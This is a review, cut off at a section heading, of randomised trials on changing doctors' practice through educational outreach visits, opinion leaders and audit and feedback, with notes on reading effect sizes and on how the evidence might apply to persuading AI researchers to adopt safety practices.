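# Changing expert practice through personal outreach: the evidence from medicine and what it implies for AI researchers

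## Personal outreach to experts and how its effects are measured

Personal outreach to experts means trying to change how trained professionals work by talking with them or showing them figures on their own work, rather than issuing a rule or mailing a document. Most of the evidence on it comes from medicine, where researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials since the 1980s. Some doctors in these trials received a visit from a trained educator, teaching from a colleague they respected, or a report on their own performance; the others usually carried on as before. People concerned about the risks of artificial intelligence want the researchers who build machine-learning systems to test, document and release those systems more carefully, but they rarely have the authority to require it. Few trials have tested outreach on these researchers, so any forecast of its effects has to rely on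 the evidence from doctors and allow for how the two professions differ.

### Why practice lags behind evidence

Doctors leave out much of the care that their own profession recommends. *The quality of health care delivered to adults in the United States* (2003) scored patients' care on 439 indicators, covering 30 conditions and preventive medicine, and found that patients received 54.9% of recommended care. *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare* (Braithwaite, Glasziou and Westbrook, 2020) put the figure at about 60% across studies from the United States, England and Australia, and argued that it had hardly changed in three decades. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a commentary on new American cholesterol recommendations, cites a registry of patients with cardiovascular disease whose cholesterol remained too high. Doctors stepped up treatment for 17.1% of them over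 two years.

The popular claim that research takes 17 years to reach practice has weaker support. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) re-examines the article most often cited for it, Balas and Boren (2000). That article gives an average of 17 years across earlier studies, but those studies defined reaching practice differently. Balas and Boren also calculated that use of landmark findings in nine areas of medicine rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year and would take 15.6 years to reach 50%. Since 50 divided by 3.2 is 15.6, this looks like a straight-line projection to a chosen threshold. A later study of five cancer-control practices, which *So what?* summarises, also found long delays, from 13 years for doctors' advice to quit smoking to 21 years for mammography.

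Some of it is overload. Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, count 188 new clinical guidelines in 2022 alone. But ignorance explains only part of it. *Why don't physicians follow clinical practice guidelines?* (1999) sorted the barriers that 120 surveys had asked about. Some doctors had never heard of a guideline or did not know its details. Others disagreed with it, doubted they could carry it out or that it would help, could not break a habit, or met obstacles outside their control. Most of the surveys (70 of 120) asked about only one type of barrier, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

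Information therefore often fails to address the reason for a doctor's decision. Soumerai and Avorn (1990), in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who prescribes a strong painkiller because patients ask for it. More data on how well aspirin works will not change what that doctor prescribes, because the doctor never doubted aspirin. They also found little or no evidence that mailed guidelines and bulletins change practice by themselves.

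### Visits, colleagues and feedback

Drug companies had long used a different method. Their sales representatives, known as detailers, visit doctors one at a time to promote particular products. Soumerai and Avorn counted about 28,000 detailers in the United States in the early 1980s, roughly one for every ten office-based doctors. A visit generally took less than ten minutes and covered two products, or three at most. Soumerai and Avorn cited companies' continued spending on these visits as part of their evidence that the visits worked. That spending is suggestive at best, but later observational studies examine the effect directly.

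The developers of academic detailing interviewed former drug company representatives and watched them on videotape to borrow their technique without the gifts and commissions. In academic detailing, also called an educational outreach visit, a trained, non-commercial educator discusses evidence interactively with one professional or a small group and asks for specific changes. The educator, often a pharmacist, first finds out the reasons for the doctor's prescribing habits. At one teaching hospital, doctors preferred the antibiotic tobramycin because they believed it was gentler on the kidneys than gentamicin. The educators raised that belief themselves and brought the studies that contradicted it. Educators also tried to offer a replacement for whatever they discouraged. For example, they gave doctors who had been prescribing drugs of little value for poor circulation in the legs a pamphlet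 on which they could "prescribe" a walking programme.

Reviews define personal outreach slightly differently. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, published *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients*, which requires a personal visit by a trained person to the professional's workplace. Rome and colleagues require interaction, which excludes lectures and recorded videos.

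An opinion leader is a professional whom colleagues name as credible and trustworthy, recruited by a programme to spread a practice among them. Unlike the educator in a detailing visit, who is a stranger relying on an institution's name, an opinion leader already has standing with colleagues and continues to work alongside them. Soumerai and Avorn describe a programme in which such doctors taught arthritis care informally, when colleagues came to them for advice. It is less clear what opinion leaders do in most trials. Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* found their methods too poorly described to determine which worked best.

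Audit and feedback relies on data more than on persuasion. Someone measures a professional's practice over a period and gives that person or team the result. Feedback with peer comparison also includes the results of colleagues or top performers. For example, a doctor might learn that he prescribes antibiotics for 60% of colds, while the lowest-prescribing tenth of his colleagues do so for 20%. Audit and feedback requires records of what each person did, which medicine has in prescription and billing systems.

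In practice, programmes mix these approaches. More than half of the 118 detailing studies that Rome and colleagues reviewed included a co-intervention, meaning anything delivered alongside the outreach, and in 38 of them it was audit and feedback. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* found that 56% of study arms also included education for clinicians. A trial that compares such a package with nothing cannot show which part caused the effect. Measuring the effect of the visit alone requires a control group that receives everything else in the package.

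### How to read an effect

Suppose doctors choose the recommended drug in 50% of suitable cases and outreach raises that to 54%. The effect is 4 percentage points, or 8% in relative terms, because 4 is 8% of 50. A rise from 4% to 8% would also be 4 percentage points, but the relative effect would be 100%. Practice also changes without outreach, so the change in the control group has to be subtracted. If visited doctors go from 50% to 56% while unvisited doctors go from 50% to 52%, the visits account for 4 percentage points of the increase.

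Relative figures can make a small change look large. Many papers report an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of cases with the practice divided by the number without it. Rome and colleagues list a Scottish trial in which a pharmacist's session, newsletters, software and small payments reduced high-risk prescribing with an odds ratio of 0.63. That is a cut of more than a third in the odds, but the fall was only 1.5 percentage points. The two figures are consistent if only about four patients in a hundred were receiving the risky drugs to begin with. For the same reason, the relative reduction of 14% that Soumerai and Avorn report from their own early trial can't be compared directly with the median of 5.6 percentage points that Cochrane calculated for visits in general.

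That starting rate is the baseline, and it limits how much outreach can improve practice. A group that already follows a recommendation in 95% of cases can gain at most 5 percentage points. In feedback trials, Cochrane found larger effects where baseline performance was lower.

Reviewers who combine many trials often give the median and the interquartile range. If seven trials had effects of −1, 0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 30 points, the median would be the middle value, 3, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results, would run from 0 to 9. The mean would be almost 7 because of the single 30-point result. Such outliers do occur, as in a trial in 19 hospitals in Argentina and Uruguay that raised the use of a drug that prevents bleeding after childbirth by 67.5 points.

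The choice of average can more than double the apparent benefit. For audit and feedback, Cochrane reports a median of 2.7 points (interquartile range 0.0 to 8.6) and a weighted mean of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) from the same 177 studies. The mean gives more weight to outcomes with more data. Its confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average. The interquartile range shows how much results differ from one another, and it probably gives someone planning a single programme more reason for caution.

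Many trials assign whole practices or hospitals to each arm, a design called cluster randomisation. If an educator visits one doctor, she may repeat the advice to the colleague next door, and the difference between visited and unvisited doctors shrinks. Randomising by cluster avoids this at a price. Doctors in the same building share local habits, managers and often patients, so their results resemble one another, and each further patient from the same practice adds less new information. The standard correction divides the sample size by

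1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike they are. With 50 practices of 20 patients each and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, and 1,000 patients carry as much information as about 513 independent ones. An analysis that skips this step produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. The problem becomes severe when clusters are few. An experiment on two companies with a thousand researchers each has two clusters, and nobody could separate the effect of the outreach from whatever else distinguished the companies.

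The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to the intervention, including those who refuse the visit, with everyone assigned to the control. In Soumerai and Avorn's trial, 92% of doctors agreed to meet the educator. If a visit moves those who accept it by 5 points and has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 4.6 points at that acceptance rate and 1 point at 20% acceptance. Leaving out the refusers would give a larger but misleading estimate, because doctors who welcome an educator may have been readier to change in the first place.

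Reviewers also grade each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct pushed the result away from the truth. Rome and colleagues rated 11 of 38 randomised detailing trials as low risk, 21 as raising some concern and 6 as high risk. The most common weaknesses were departures from the planned intervention and the way trials recruited participants. The non-randomised studies were weaker because 56 of the 80 had no control group, so improvements that would have happened anyway would have counted as effects of detailing.

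### Knowledge, attitude, behaviour and benefit

Studies of outreach measure four outcomes: whether professionals know the recommendation (knowledge), whether they agree with it or say they intend to follow it (attitude), what they then do (behaviour), and whether patients are healthier or, in the case of AI, fewer people are harmed (final benefit). Evaluators of medical training often use a finer scale, which *ENGAGE* sets out in seven levels from participation and satisfaction up to population health, but these four outcomes are enough to catch most mistakes.

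Doctors can agree with a recommendation without changing their practice much, as happened after a Canadian consensus statement on caesarean birth. *Obstetrical attitudes and practices before and after the Canadian consensus conference statement* reports that obstetricians were well aware of the recommendations and agreed with them. In hypothetical cases, they favoured letting women with a previous caesarean attempt labour. However, they remembered surprisingly little of the detailed recommendations, and hospital statistics showed that caesareans remained very common, with a small decline among women who had already had one. Neither a lack of facilities nor restrictive hospital policies explained the gap between the obstetricians' views and their practice.

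Self-report is a poor substitute for checking what people do. *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (Adams, Soumerai and colleagues, 1999) covers ten studies that measured adherence both by self-report and by records or observation. Clinicians overstated their adherence in 87% of 37 comparisons, by a median of 27 points. That error is several times the typical effect of an outreach visit. Adams and colleagues suspect that guidelines create pressure to give the approved answer. If they are right, outreach could raise self-reported adherence without changing practice, and a survey would wrongly show that it had worked.

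There is a similar gap between what scientists say they report and what appears in published papers. In *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*, a survey of people who experiment on live animals, 44% said they had reported randomisation in their latest paper, while reviews of the published literature found it in 27% of papers. For sample-size calculations, the figures were 18% and 0.5%. Unusually careful researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would explain some of the difference.

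Intentions predict behaviour, but a change in intentions produces a much smaller change in behaviour. *Assessing mental health clinicians’ intentions to adopt evidence-based treatments* cites a pooled analysis of 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, and behaviour changed by 0.36.

It is even harder to measure whether a change in doctors' behaviour benefits patients. Cochrane judged that opinion leaders probably improve doctors' practice, but only three studies contributed data on whether patients fared better, and the certainty of that evidence was very low. A change in practice is only as beneficial as the new practice itself. If earlier trials have shown that a drug saves lives, it is reasonable to use increased prescribing as a proxy for lives saved. AI safety measures seldom have comparable evidence that they work.

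### Safety practices in AI research

The nearest equivalent to a prescription is a safety practice, which is an observable action that an AI researcher or developer takes to find, reduce or report risk. Believing that safety matters or signing an open letter does not count. The table gives five examples. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. A model card is a short document describing a model's uses and limits.

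| Safety practice | What an outsider could count | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an evaluation of misuse or dangerous capabilities with a model | Share of model releases that include one | The research group, which must find the time and computing power; in a company, the employer also approves publication |
| Documenting limitations and known failures | Share of papers or model cards that describe specific ones | The individual lead author, with the co-authors' agreement |
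| Warning a developer about a flaw before publishing it | Share of papers on attacks that record a prior warning | The individual or the research group |
| Putting safeguards on released weights, such as screening who may download them or removing hazardous training data | Share of weight releases with a stated safeguard | The employer; in a university, often the group that trained the model |
| Reporting incidents to a regulator or public database | Reports filed, set against incidents known from other sources | The employer; an individual can usually report only internally without permission |

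The last column shows the biggest difference from medicine. A doctor convinced by a visit can act on it with the next patient, but a company researcher who comes to favour incident reporting may not have the authority to introduce it. Outreach could then fully succeed in changing the researcher's knowledge and attitude without changing behaviour, unless the researcher persuades whoever does decide.

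Counting is also harder than with prescriptions. A group can satisfy the first row with a perfunctory evaluation, so a serious study would have to grade the quality of each evaluation as well as check that it was done. Incident reports are the hardest to interpret, because more reports could mean more candour or more incidents.

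## Randomised trials of visits to doctors

Researchers have usually tested academic detailing on prescribing, which they can measure without asking doctors anything. In 1983, Avorn and Soumerai at Harvard Medical School published the trial that made the method known. Their 1990 paper explains how they prepared and carried out a visit, and programmes as far away as Nepal have since followed their approach.

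### How a visit works

A programme starts from a particular decision that doctors should make differently. Soumerai and Avorn describe a team in Tennessee that searched insurance claims and found general practitioners prescribing tetracycline to children. This antibiotic can permanently discolour growing teeth, so the team asked the doctors to prescribe safer antibiotics instead. The team also hoped they would prescribe fewer antibiotics of any kind for colds, but that was harder to measure.

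The organisers then look for the motives behind the decision. They may bring a few doctors together to talk frankly about why they choose one drug over another. A skilled interviewer can draw out reasons that doctors would rather not admit, such as giving tranquillisers to patients with dementia because the nursing home's staff want the patients quiet. Doctors who volunteer for these discussions may not be typical, so Soumerai and Avorn recommend holding several and then surveying a broader sample. The findings determine what the visitor talks about. For doctors who were giving in to patients' requests, the Harvard team prepared ways of handling the request and leaflets to hand out.

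The Harvard visitors were clinical pharmacists with doctorates, mostly junior faculty who did the work part-time. They studied a manual and then trained for about two days. They watched videotapes of a former drug company representative presenting the material to Avorn, who played hostile, indifferent and receptive doctors. Then they practised on one another on camera for half a day and tried the presentation on some randomly chosen doctors before the study's visits began. Drug company representatives in Europe trained for an average of 14 weeks, according to a survey that Soumerai and Avorn cite, but the pharmacists already knew the pharmacology.

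A visitor needs credibility before the conversation starts, and it comes mainly from the sponsor. The Harvard pharmacists came from a medical school, and the state medical society backed the Tennessee programme. Soumerai and Avorn think this neutral sponsorship was an important reason why 92% of doctors agreed to a visit. Inside a hospital, an endorsement from its own infectious disease specialists can also give a visitor credibility.

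During the visit, the pharmacist asks why the doctor uses the drug and chooses arguments to fit the answer. Asking too many questions is a mistake, because doctors start to feel tested. The pharmacist also acknowledges the merits of the doctor's current choice before arguing against it, because a doctor who already knows those merits will distrust a visitor who ignores them.

People remember only a few points from a conversation, so the visitor makes a few, repeats them and leaves a short illustrated brochure. The visitor asks for something specific and, if possible, suggests an alternative rather than only asking the doctor to do less of something. One leaflet, for nursing homes, suggested tucking residents in with a gentle touch instead of giving them a sedative. On the back, it recommended less caffeine, fewer naps and more exercise during the day.

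On a return visit, the pharmacist asks how the change has gone for the doctor and the patients, praises what went well and works through the cases that went badly.

Soumerai and Avorn did not test these ingredients separately. A trial of their method can show that the whole visit works, but not that any one ingredient, such as the two-sided argument, contributed.

### The Harvard and Tennessee trials

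For the 1983 trial, Avorn and Soumerai used the records of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to select 435 doctors in Arkansas, New Hampshire, Vermont and Washington, D.C. All were moderate to heavy prescribers of at least one of three kinds of drug. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Avorn (2005), in a review first published in 1989, explain the objection to each. Propoxyphene was a weak painkiller that people could abuse. Vasodilators, meant to widen blood vessels, did not work for the senility and leg pain that doctors prescribed them for. Cephalexin was an effective but expensive antibiotic.

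Avorn and Soumerai randomly assigned the doctors to three groups. The control group received nothing. A second group, of 132 doctors, received "un-advertisements" by post, colour brochures that used the headlines and graphics of drug advertising to urge restraint. The third group received the brochures and two visits from a pharmacist. The pharmacists did not show doctors their own prescribing figures, so the trial tested education without feedback.

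The researchers compared prescribing in the nine months before and after the programme. Visited doctors cut their use of the target drugs by 14% relative to the control group (p = 0.0001; chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 10,000 trials). Doctors who received only the printed material did not differ significantly from the control group. A later analysis put their reduction at 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Even if that reduction was real, the visits would account for most of the 14%.

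Reducing prescriptions of one poor drug does not help if doctors switch to another. Soumerai and Avorn checked for such switching and detected only a rise in prescriptions of aspirin, which the pharmacists had recommended in place of propoxyphene.

*Predictors of physician prescribing change in an educational experiment* (1987) re-analysed the same trial to see which doctors had responded. Age, specialty, board certification, rural or urban practice and previous use of the drugs made little difference. Doctors who had two visits changed their prescribing about twice as much as those who had one, but the total time spent with the visitor did not matter. Later advice to make several short visits draws on this finding, but the trial did not randomise doctors to one visit or two. The programme offered two visits to every doctor assigned to visits, so those who had only one may have been less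 interested or harder to reach.

Schaffner and colleagues published the Tennessee trial in the same year. They selected 223 doctors who heavily prescribed antibiotics that should rarely or never be used in office practice, and 300 who heavily prescribed oral cephalosporins, which are safe and effective but expensive. Some doctors received an attractive brochure, some a visit from a pharmacist and some a visit from a physician. Each visit lasted less than 15 minutes and covered the brochure's contents. The researchers used large regional comparison groups instead of randomising individual doctors, and they adjusted for a strong general decline in the use of these drugs. The table gives the results for the antibiotics to be avoided, relative to the comparison group.

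| Intervention | Doctors prescribing the drugs at all | Patients per doctor receiving them | Prescriptions per doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brochure by post | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Visit by a pharmacist | No significant effect | No significant effect | Down 34% |
| Visit by a physician | Down 18% | Down 44% | Down 54% |

Only about a third of the doctors seemed to have kept the brochure. The pharmacist's result is odd because doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for the drugs, even though about as many doctors went on prescribing them to about as many patients.

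The Tennessee results suggest that who makes the visit can matter a good deal, since the content was the same. But they can't separate the effect of the pharmacist's profession from that of her age, sex, seniority or personal manner. Soumerai and colleagues warn against concluding that doctors listen only to other doctors, because Tennessee sent a single pharmacist, a woman who had recently graduated, while the visiting physicians were experienced senior practitioners. In the Harvard trial, seven pharmacists had succeeded, with two visits instead of one.

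The Tennessee team got a much weaker result with diazepam, the tranquilliser sold as Valium. Physicians visited 43 of the heaviest prescribers and left a schedule for weaning patients off the drug. Over the following year, diazepam prescribing fell no faster among these doctors than among 142 in the comparison group. Long-term use did fall by 18% relative to the comparison group, but only in a subgroup analysis. Perhaps doctors find it easier to choose a different antibiotic for the next patient than to take a tranquilliser away from someone who has used it for years.

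A smaller trial in New Mexico randomised 33 doctors who often prescribed tetracycline for colds. Seventeen of them each spent half an hour with a physician who brought figures on that doctor's own prescribing. The visits seemed to help, as 8 of the 17 went on prescribing tetracycline inappropriately, compared with 15 of the 16 doctors in the control group. However, the visited doctors had started with almost twice the prescribing rate of the others, so the groups were hard to compare.

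### What the reviews found

Studies without a proper control group make visits and other programmes look better than they are. Soumerai and colleagues collected studies of prescribing and found that 85% of the badly controlled ones reported success, compared with 55% of the well-controlled ones. Every uncontrolled study of printed material alone reported an effect, but no adequately controlled study did. In several of the randomised trials, doctors who had received no education also improved.

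Cochrane's review, *Educational outreach visits* (2007), included only randomised trials with an objective measure of practice or patient health. It covered 69 of them, with more than 15,000 health professionals. The main analysis used 34 comparisons between an intervention that included a visit and no intervention, and left out trials at high risk of bias. It produced three medians that later papers sometimes confuse:

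| Type of practice | Comparisons | Median effect, percentage points | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All practice | 34 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Prescribing | 17 | 4.8 | 3.0 to 6.5 |
| Other practice | 17 | 6.0 | 3.6 to 16.0 |

The figure for prescribing is therefore 4.8 points. Rome and colleagues give it correctly in their discussion, but their introduction attributes the 5.6 to prescribing. The ranges matter more than this small difference. Visits had fairly uniform effects on prescribing, while for everything else a quarter of the results were 16 points or more. Cochrane's reviewers tested eight possible explanations for the variation and found none convincing, which is not surprising with 31 usable comparisons.

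These medians are for programmes that included a visit, often alongside other interventions, so they don't measure the effect of the visit alone. Eight further trials compared such programmes with a different intervention, usually audit and feedback, and the programmes with visits were slightly more effective.

Rome and colleagues reviewed 118 studies published from 2007 to 2022, starting where the Cochrane review ended. They summarised results only for the 36 studies at lowest risk of bias, of which 32 were randomised. These studies reported 67 prescribing outcomes, of which 36 (54%) improved significantly. For the 57 outcomes that could be expressed in percentage points, the median improvement was 4.0 points (interquartile range 0.3 to 11.3). In the randomised trials alone, the median was 4.7 points.

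The average effect was 4 or 5 points in both reviews, which covered different trials, mostly a generation apart. The newer results vary more, and a quarter of the newer outcomes improved by 0.3 points or less, or got worse. This may be partly because Rome and colleagues included trials in which the control group also received something, such as mailed guidelines or feedback, whereas Cochrane's main analysis included only trials in which the control group received nothing.

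Rome and colleagues report a more flattering figure in their abstract, where they say that 69% of the 36 studies improved at least one prescribing outcome. Studies that measured more outcomes had more chances to meet that standard. Half of the studies improved every outcome they measured, seven improved some, and 11 improved none.

Results reported as "significant" also need some care, because Rome and colleagues accepted each trial's own statistical analysis. They count a trial in six San Diego children's clinics as a success. Vaccination rates rose significantly in the visited clinics, from 55.5% to 63.1%, and not significantly in the others, from 73.0% to 77.4%. But the increases differ by only 3.2 points, and six clinics are too few to distinguish that difference from chance.

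Avorn contributed to the Harvard trial, the 1989 review and the 2025 review. The search for the 2025 review began as a project for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs a large detailing programme. These ties don't mean the numbers are wrong, but they make Cochrane's similar result more reassuring than another review by researchers with the same ties would be.

### Individual or group visits, alone or in a package

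Group sessions reach more people per hour of the educator's time than individual visits, so it would be useful to know how much less effective they are. Rome and colleagues compared outcomes by the format of the visit and by whether the programme included a co-intervention.

| Design | Outcomes that improved significantly | Median change, percentage points | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
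| Individual meetings | 20 of 29 (69%) | 6.8 | 0.2 to 20.0 |
| Group, mixed or unspecified | 16 of 38 (42%) | 3.0 | 0.5 to 7.2 |
| With a co-intervention | 26 of 38 (68%) | 5.4 | 1.3 to 10.6 |
| Visits alone | 10 of 29 (34%) | 1.6 | 0.0 to 12.6 |

Individual meetings had a higher share of successful outcomes than other formats (p = 0.047), and packages had a higher share than visits alone (p = 0.007). Neither difference was significant when measured by the size of the change (p = 0.20 and p = 0.15). The medians also favoured individual meetings and packages, and the results were so scattered that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. But a success rate also depends on how many doctors and patients a trial had, because a large trial can detect a change that a small one would miss.

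The evidence for individual meetings is weaker than the evidence for packages. Rome and colleagues tested seven characteristics of the studies, and seven tests might produce roughly one p-value near 0.05 by chance. A common correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. The result for packages just about meets that threshold, while the result for individual meetings misses it by a wide margin. The tests also treated several outcomes from one trial as if they were independent, which tends to make p-values too small. Finally, the trial teams chose their own formats, so teams that paid for individual visits may have differed in other ways from teams that held group sessions.

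A fairer test randomises doctors between individual and group visits. Cochrane found three trials that did this, with mixed results. Group sessions have worked in some places. In Norway, trained physicians visited groups of general practitioners twice and gave them feedback on their prescribing. The share of respiratory infections treated with antibiotics fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to a control group that had similar sessions on another subject. In North Carolina, an introductory lecture and four one-hour group sessions, together with a handheld cholesterol calculator and data on the practice's own patients, improved cholesterol treatment by 9.7 points. It is reasonable to prefer individual visits where doctors have different reasons for the same habit, but the trials do not show that visits stop working when doctors are seen in groups.

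As for packages, a few trials gave the control group everything except the visit, and their results are discouraging:

- In Ireland, 98 practices received a report on their prescribing by post, and some of them also had a visit to discuss it. The visit made no significant difference to antibiotics in one trial or to heart drugs in another.
- In Connecticut, 42 nursing homes received a toolkit on antipsychotic drugs, with or without feedback on their prescribing. Adding visits did not significantly reduce use.
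- In 14 American practices, computer alerts plus a group session reduced prescribing of heavily advertised sleeping pills by about a quarter relative to usual care. Alerts without the session had a similar effect.

Rome and colleagues count the trial of sleeping pills among those that succeeded on every outcome, although on this evidence the session was unnecessary. The Harvard trial, by contrast, suggests that the visit mattered, because the printed material achieved little without the pharmacist. In a German trial, both groups of doctors received a lecture on heart failure, and one group also received four sessions with individual feedback. The extra sessions increased prescribing of only one of the three recommended drug classes, although more patients reached the target dose of the other two. There is good evidence that programmes that include a visit improve prescribing by a few percentage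 points, but much less evidence that the visit adds anything to reminders and feedback that doctors already get.

### Why some visits work and others fail

The largest effect from visits alone comes from Nepal. Khanal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Academic Detailing Programme on Childhood Diarrhoea Management*, studied 209 health workers in one district. None were doctors, and most were health assistants and auxiliary staff in pharmacies and rural health posts. The international guideline recommends rehydration salts and zinc for a child with diarrhoea who is not dehydrated, but many of the workers were also giving antibiotics, vitamins or drugs against parasites.

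A pharmacist or a doctor visited each worker in the intervention group four times, a month apart, for 10 to 20 minutes each time. The visits covered treatment in the clinic, treatment at home and the evidence for each drug, and included a summary. To measure the effect, the researchers sent students posing as clients, each with a healthy child aged three or four and a rehearsed list of symptoms. A worker counted as following the guideline only if they prescribed both salts and zinc and nothing else.

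Adherence rose from 8.3% to 65.1% within about two weeks of the last visit and was 69.7% three months later. In the control group, it rose from 6% to 16.0% and then to 19.0%. Subtracting the control group's improvement leaves an effect of about 48 points at three months, ten times the usual figure.

Some of that is probably real. Hardly anyone followed the guideline at baseline, the correct treatment was simple, and most programmes make fewer than four visits. But the workers knew that a disguised client would come three times during the study. After four visits about childhood diarrhoea, they must have found it fairly easy to recognise a stranger who described diarrhoea in a cheerful child, so the trial may have measured what they had learned to say as much as what they did for sick children. Khanal and colleagues also assigned people by odd and even numbers on a list, which lets anyone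 with the list predict who will get the visits, and they excluded from the analysis workers who had moved away or closed their clinics. Rome and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as low, which seems generous.

Liebschutz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Boston with 53 primary care doctors who prescribed opioids for long periods. Both groups had an electronic registry. Each doctor in the intervention group also had one visit from an expert in opioid prescribing, and a nurse helped to monitor the patients. Care that followed the guideline rose by 29.1 points more in the intervention group, but patients were no less likely to obtain early refills, which can be a sign of misuse. The improvement may owe more to the nurse's monitoring than to any change in what the doctors did.

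Willis and colleagues tried one method on four targets in 178 English general practices. Each practice had computer prompts, feedback on its own performance and a half-hour session with a pharmacist. Risky combinations of anti-inflammatory and antiplatelet drugs fell by 1.1 points, and the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. There was no change in the share of patients with well-controlled diabetes, the share with well-controlled blood pressure, or the use of blood thinners in patients with an irregular heartbeat.

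A doctor can stop a risky prescription in a moment, while controlling diabetes takes months and depends on the patient. This difference explains two of the failures, but not why visits failed to increase the use of blood thinners, which a doctor can also simply prescribe. A trial of 79 clinicians in Massachusetts also failed to increase the use of blood thinners, even with monthly reports and electronic messages before appointments. Doctors may hesitate to prescribe these drugs because they would have caused the harm if a patient bled, but neither result establishes that.

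Some trials found that visits had no effect. Eccles and colleagues sent pharmacists to British practices, once or twice for 20 to 45 minutes, to promote cheaper antidepressants. The 72 practices in the trial prescribed the same mix of antidepressants whether they had a visit or only received guidelines in the post. Eccles and colleagues described the visits as untargeted, whereas the Harvard programme had selected doctors who prescribed a lot of the wrong drugs. In a Pennsylvania trial with 828 primary care practitioners, visits did not increase testing and treatment for osteoporosis. *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination* (Pinto, Heleno and colleagues, 2018) found no effect in an 18-month trial in Lisbon.

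Tadrous and colleagues did not reduce the share of residents taking antipsychotic drugs daily in 40 Ontario nursing homes. The Connecticut trial had also failed with these drugs. A non-randomised study in 25 Australian nursing homes had better results, at least at first. After six months, antipsychotic use had fallen by 4.6 points and use of tranquillisers such as diazepam by 7.5 points. That programme included training for nurses and pharmacists as well as meetings with prescribers. If nursing staff ask for sedation, a doctor persuaded by a visit will still be under pressure to prescribe it.

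In the better studies that Rome and colleagues reviewed, 8 of 11 antibiotic outcomes improved significantly, but only 4 of 14 mental health outcomes did. The median change in mental health was 0.9 points. The difference between types of drug was not statistically significant, but it fits the diazepam result in Tennessee and the nursing-home trials. I would expect less from visits that ask doctors to withdraw a drug that patients or staff have come to rely on.

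Patients can also prompt doctors to change. In *Diabetes Deprescribing in Older Adults* (2025), 211 primary care doctors in northern California attended at least one detailing session on cutting back diabetes drugs that can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The trial then randomised 450 of their patients, all aged 75 or over, to receive one of two handouts before an appointment. One encouraged them to discuss reducing their medication, and the other was about healthy living. Six months later, doctors had reduced the drugs for 15.8% of patients given the deprescribing handout and 9.0% of the rest, an adjusted difference of 7.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.6). The difference was about the same at a year. Episodes of severe low blood sugar did not differ significantly between the groups.

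Every doctor in that trial received the detailing session, so the trial measures only the effect of adding the handout. Without a group of unvisited doctors, we can't tell how many of the 9.0% would have had their drugs reduced anyway. The result does show that adding a patient handout to a visit can have a larger effect than the average visit has compared with no visit.

Two projects in Michigan have applied the method to dentists who prescribe opioids. The University of Michigan's *Effect of Academic Detailing on Opioid Prescribing by Dentists* randomised 92 dentists who prescribed more opioids to teenagers and young adults than at least 85% of their peers. Half were assigned to one session. The researchers never contacted the other half, but could follow their prescriptions through a commercial database. The trial's registry entry lists it as completed but gives no results. The other project,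 *Effect of Academic Detailing to Reduce Opioid Prescribing in Dentistry*, enrols all 90 dentists in a continuing education course and randomises half of them to one or two visits as well, so any difference between the groups would come from the visits.

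## Randomised trials that work through respected colleagues

Doctors also learn from one another, without any visitor. When Lomas wrote *Retailing Research* (1993), the American Medical Association had listed more than 1,200 practice guidelines. Lomas argued that these did not address other influences on doctors' decisions, such as patients, fees, hospital rules and the views of other doctors. Lomas thought that local colleagues were perhaps more influential than medical associations or disciplinary bodies, and that everyday conversation with them could help bring research into practice.

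### How programmes find and use opinion leaders

Most programmes find opinion leaders by asking their colleagues. Doctors receive a questionnaire describing someone who is knowledgeable, humane and good at teaching, and they name the colleagues who fit. About 15 of the 24 trials in *Local opinion leaders*, the full version of the Cochrane review (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), used this survey, known as the sociometric method. Most of the others used the informant method, in which a few well-placed people say who has influence. Only one trial used self-designation, in which doctors rate their own influence, and it also used informants. None of the trials used observation, in which a researcher watches a department at work and notes whom people consult.

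Some feedback trials use champions, who differ from opinion leaders because management appoints them. Colleagues may therefore be responding to the champion's rank.

Survey response rates ranged from 30% to 67%, and doctors who never replied may not respect the person their colleagues chose. Different methods also identify different people. A leader on one clinical question may have no special standing on another, and standing changes over time, so a long programme may have to repeat the search. The median effect was 10 percentage points in trials that used the survey and 11 in trials that used informants. The comparison is weak because the trials differed in many other ways, but it gives no reason to run a full survey where a few insiders already know whom their colleagues respect.

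The leaders' involvement ranged from little more than signing a letter to coaching colleagues for months. In one Canadian trial, five specialists endorsed a one-page summary of the evidence on heart drugs, which the researchers faxed to patients' doctors. Most of the doctors received a single fax. In three Canadian children's hospitals, coaches met nurses every two weeks, at least ten times each, and used the nurses' own records to discuss how they had handled children's pain.

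Three trials tested faxed summaries of this kind, and two found no effect. The third succeeded, perhaps because doctors also received reminders and nurses telephoned patients. A respected colleague's name on a document does not seem to be enough to change practice. It is hard to say what else leaders should do, because the trials reported so little. Flodgren and colleagues found only six trials that clearly described how often leaders dealt with their colleagues, and 16 that gave no description.

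### Births after a caesarean in Canada

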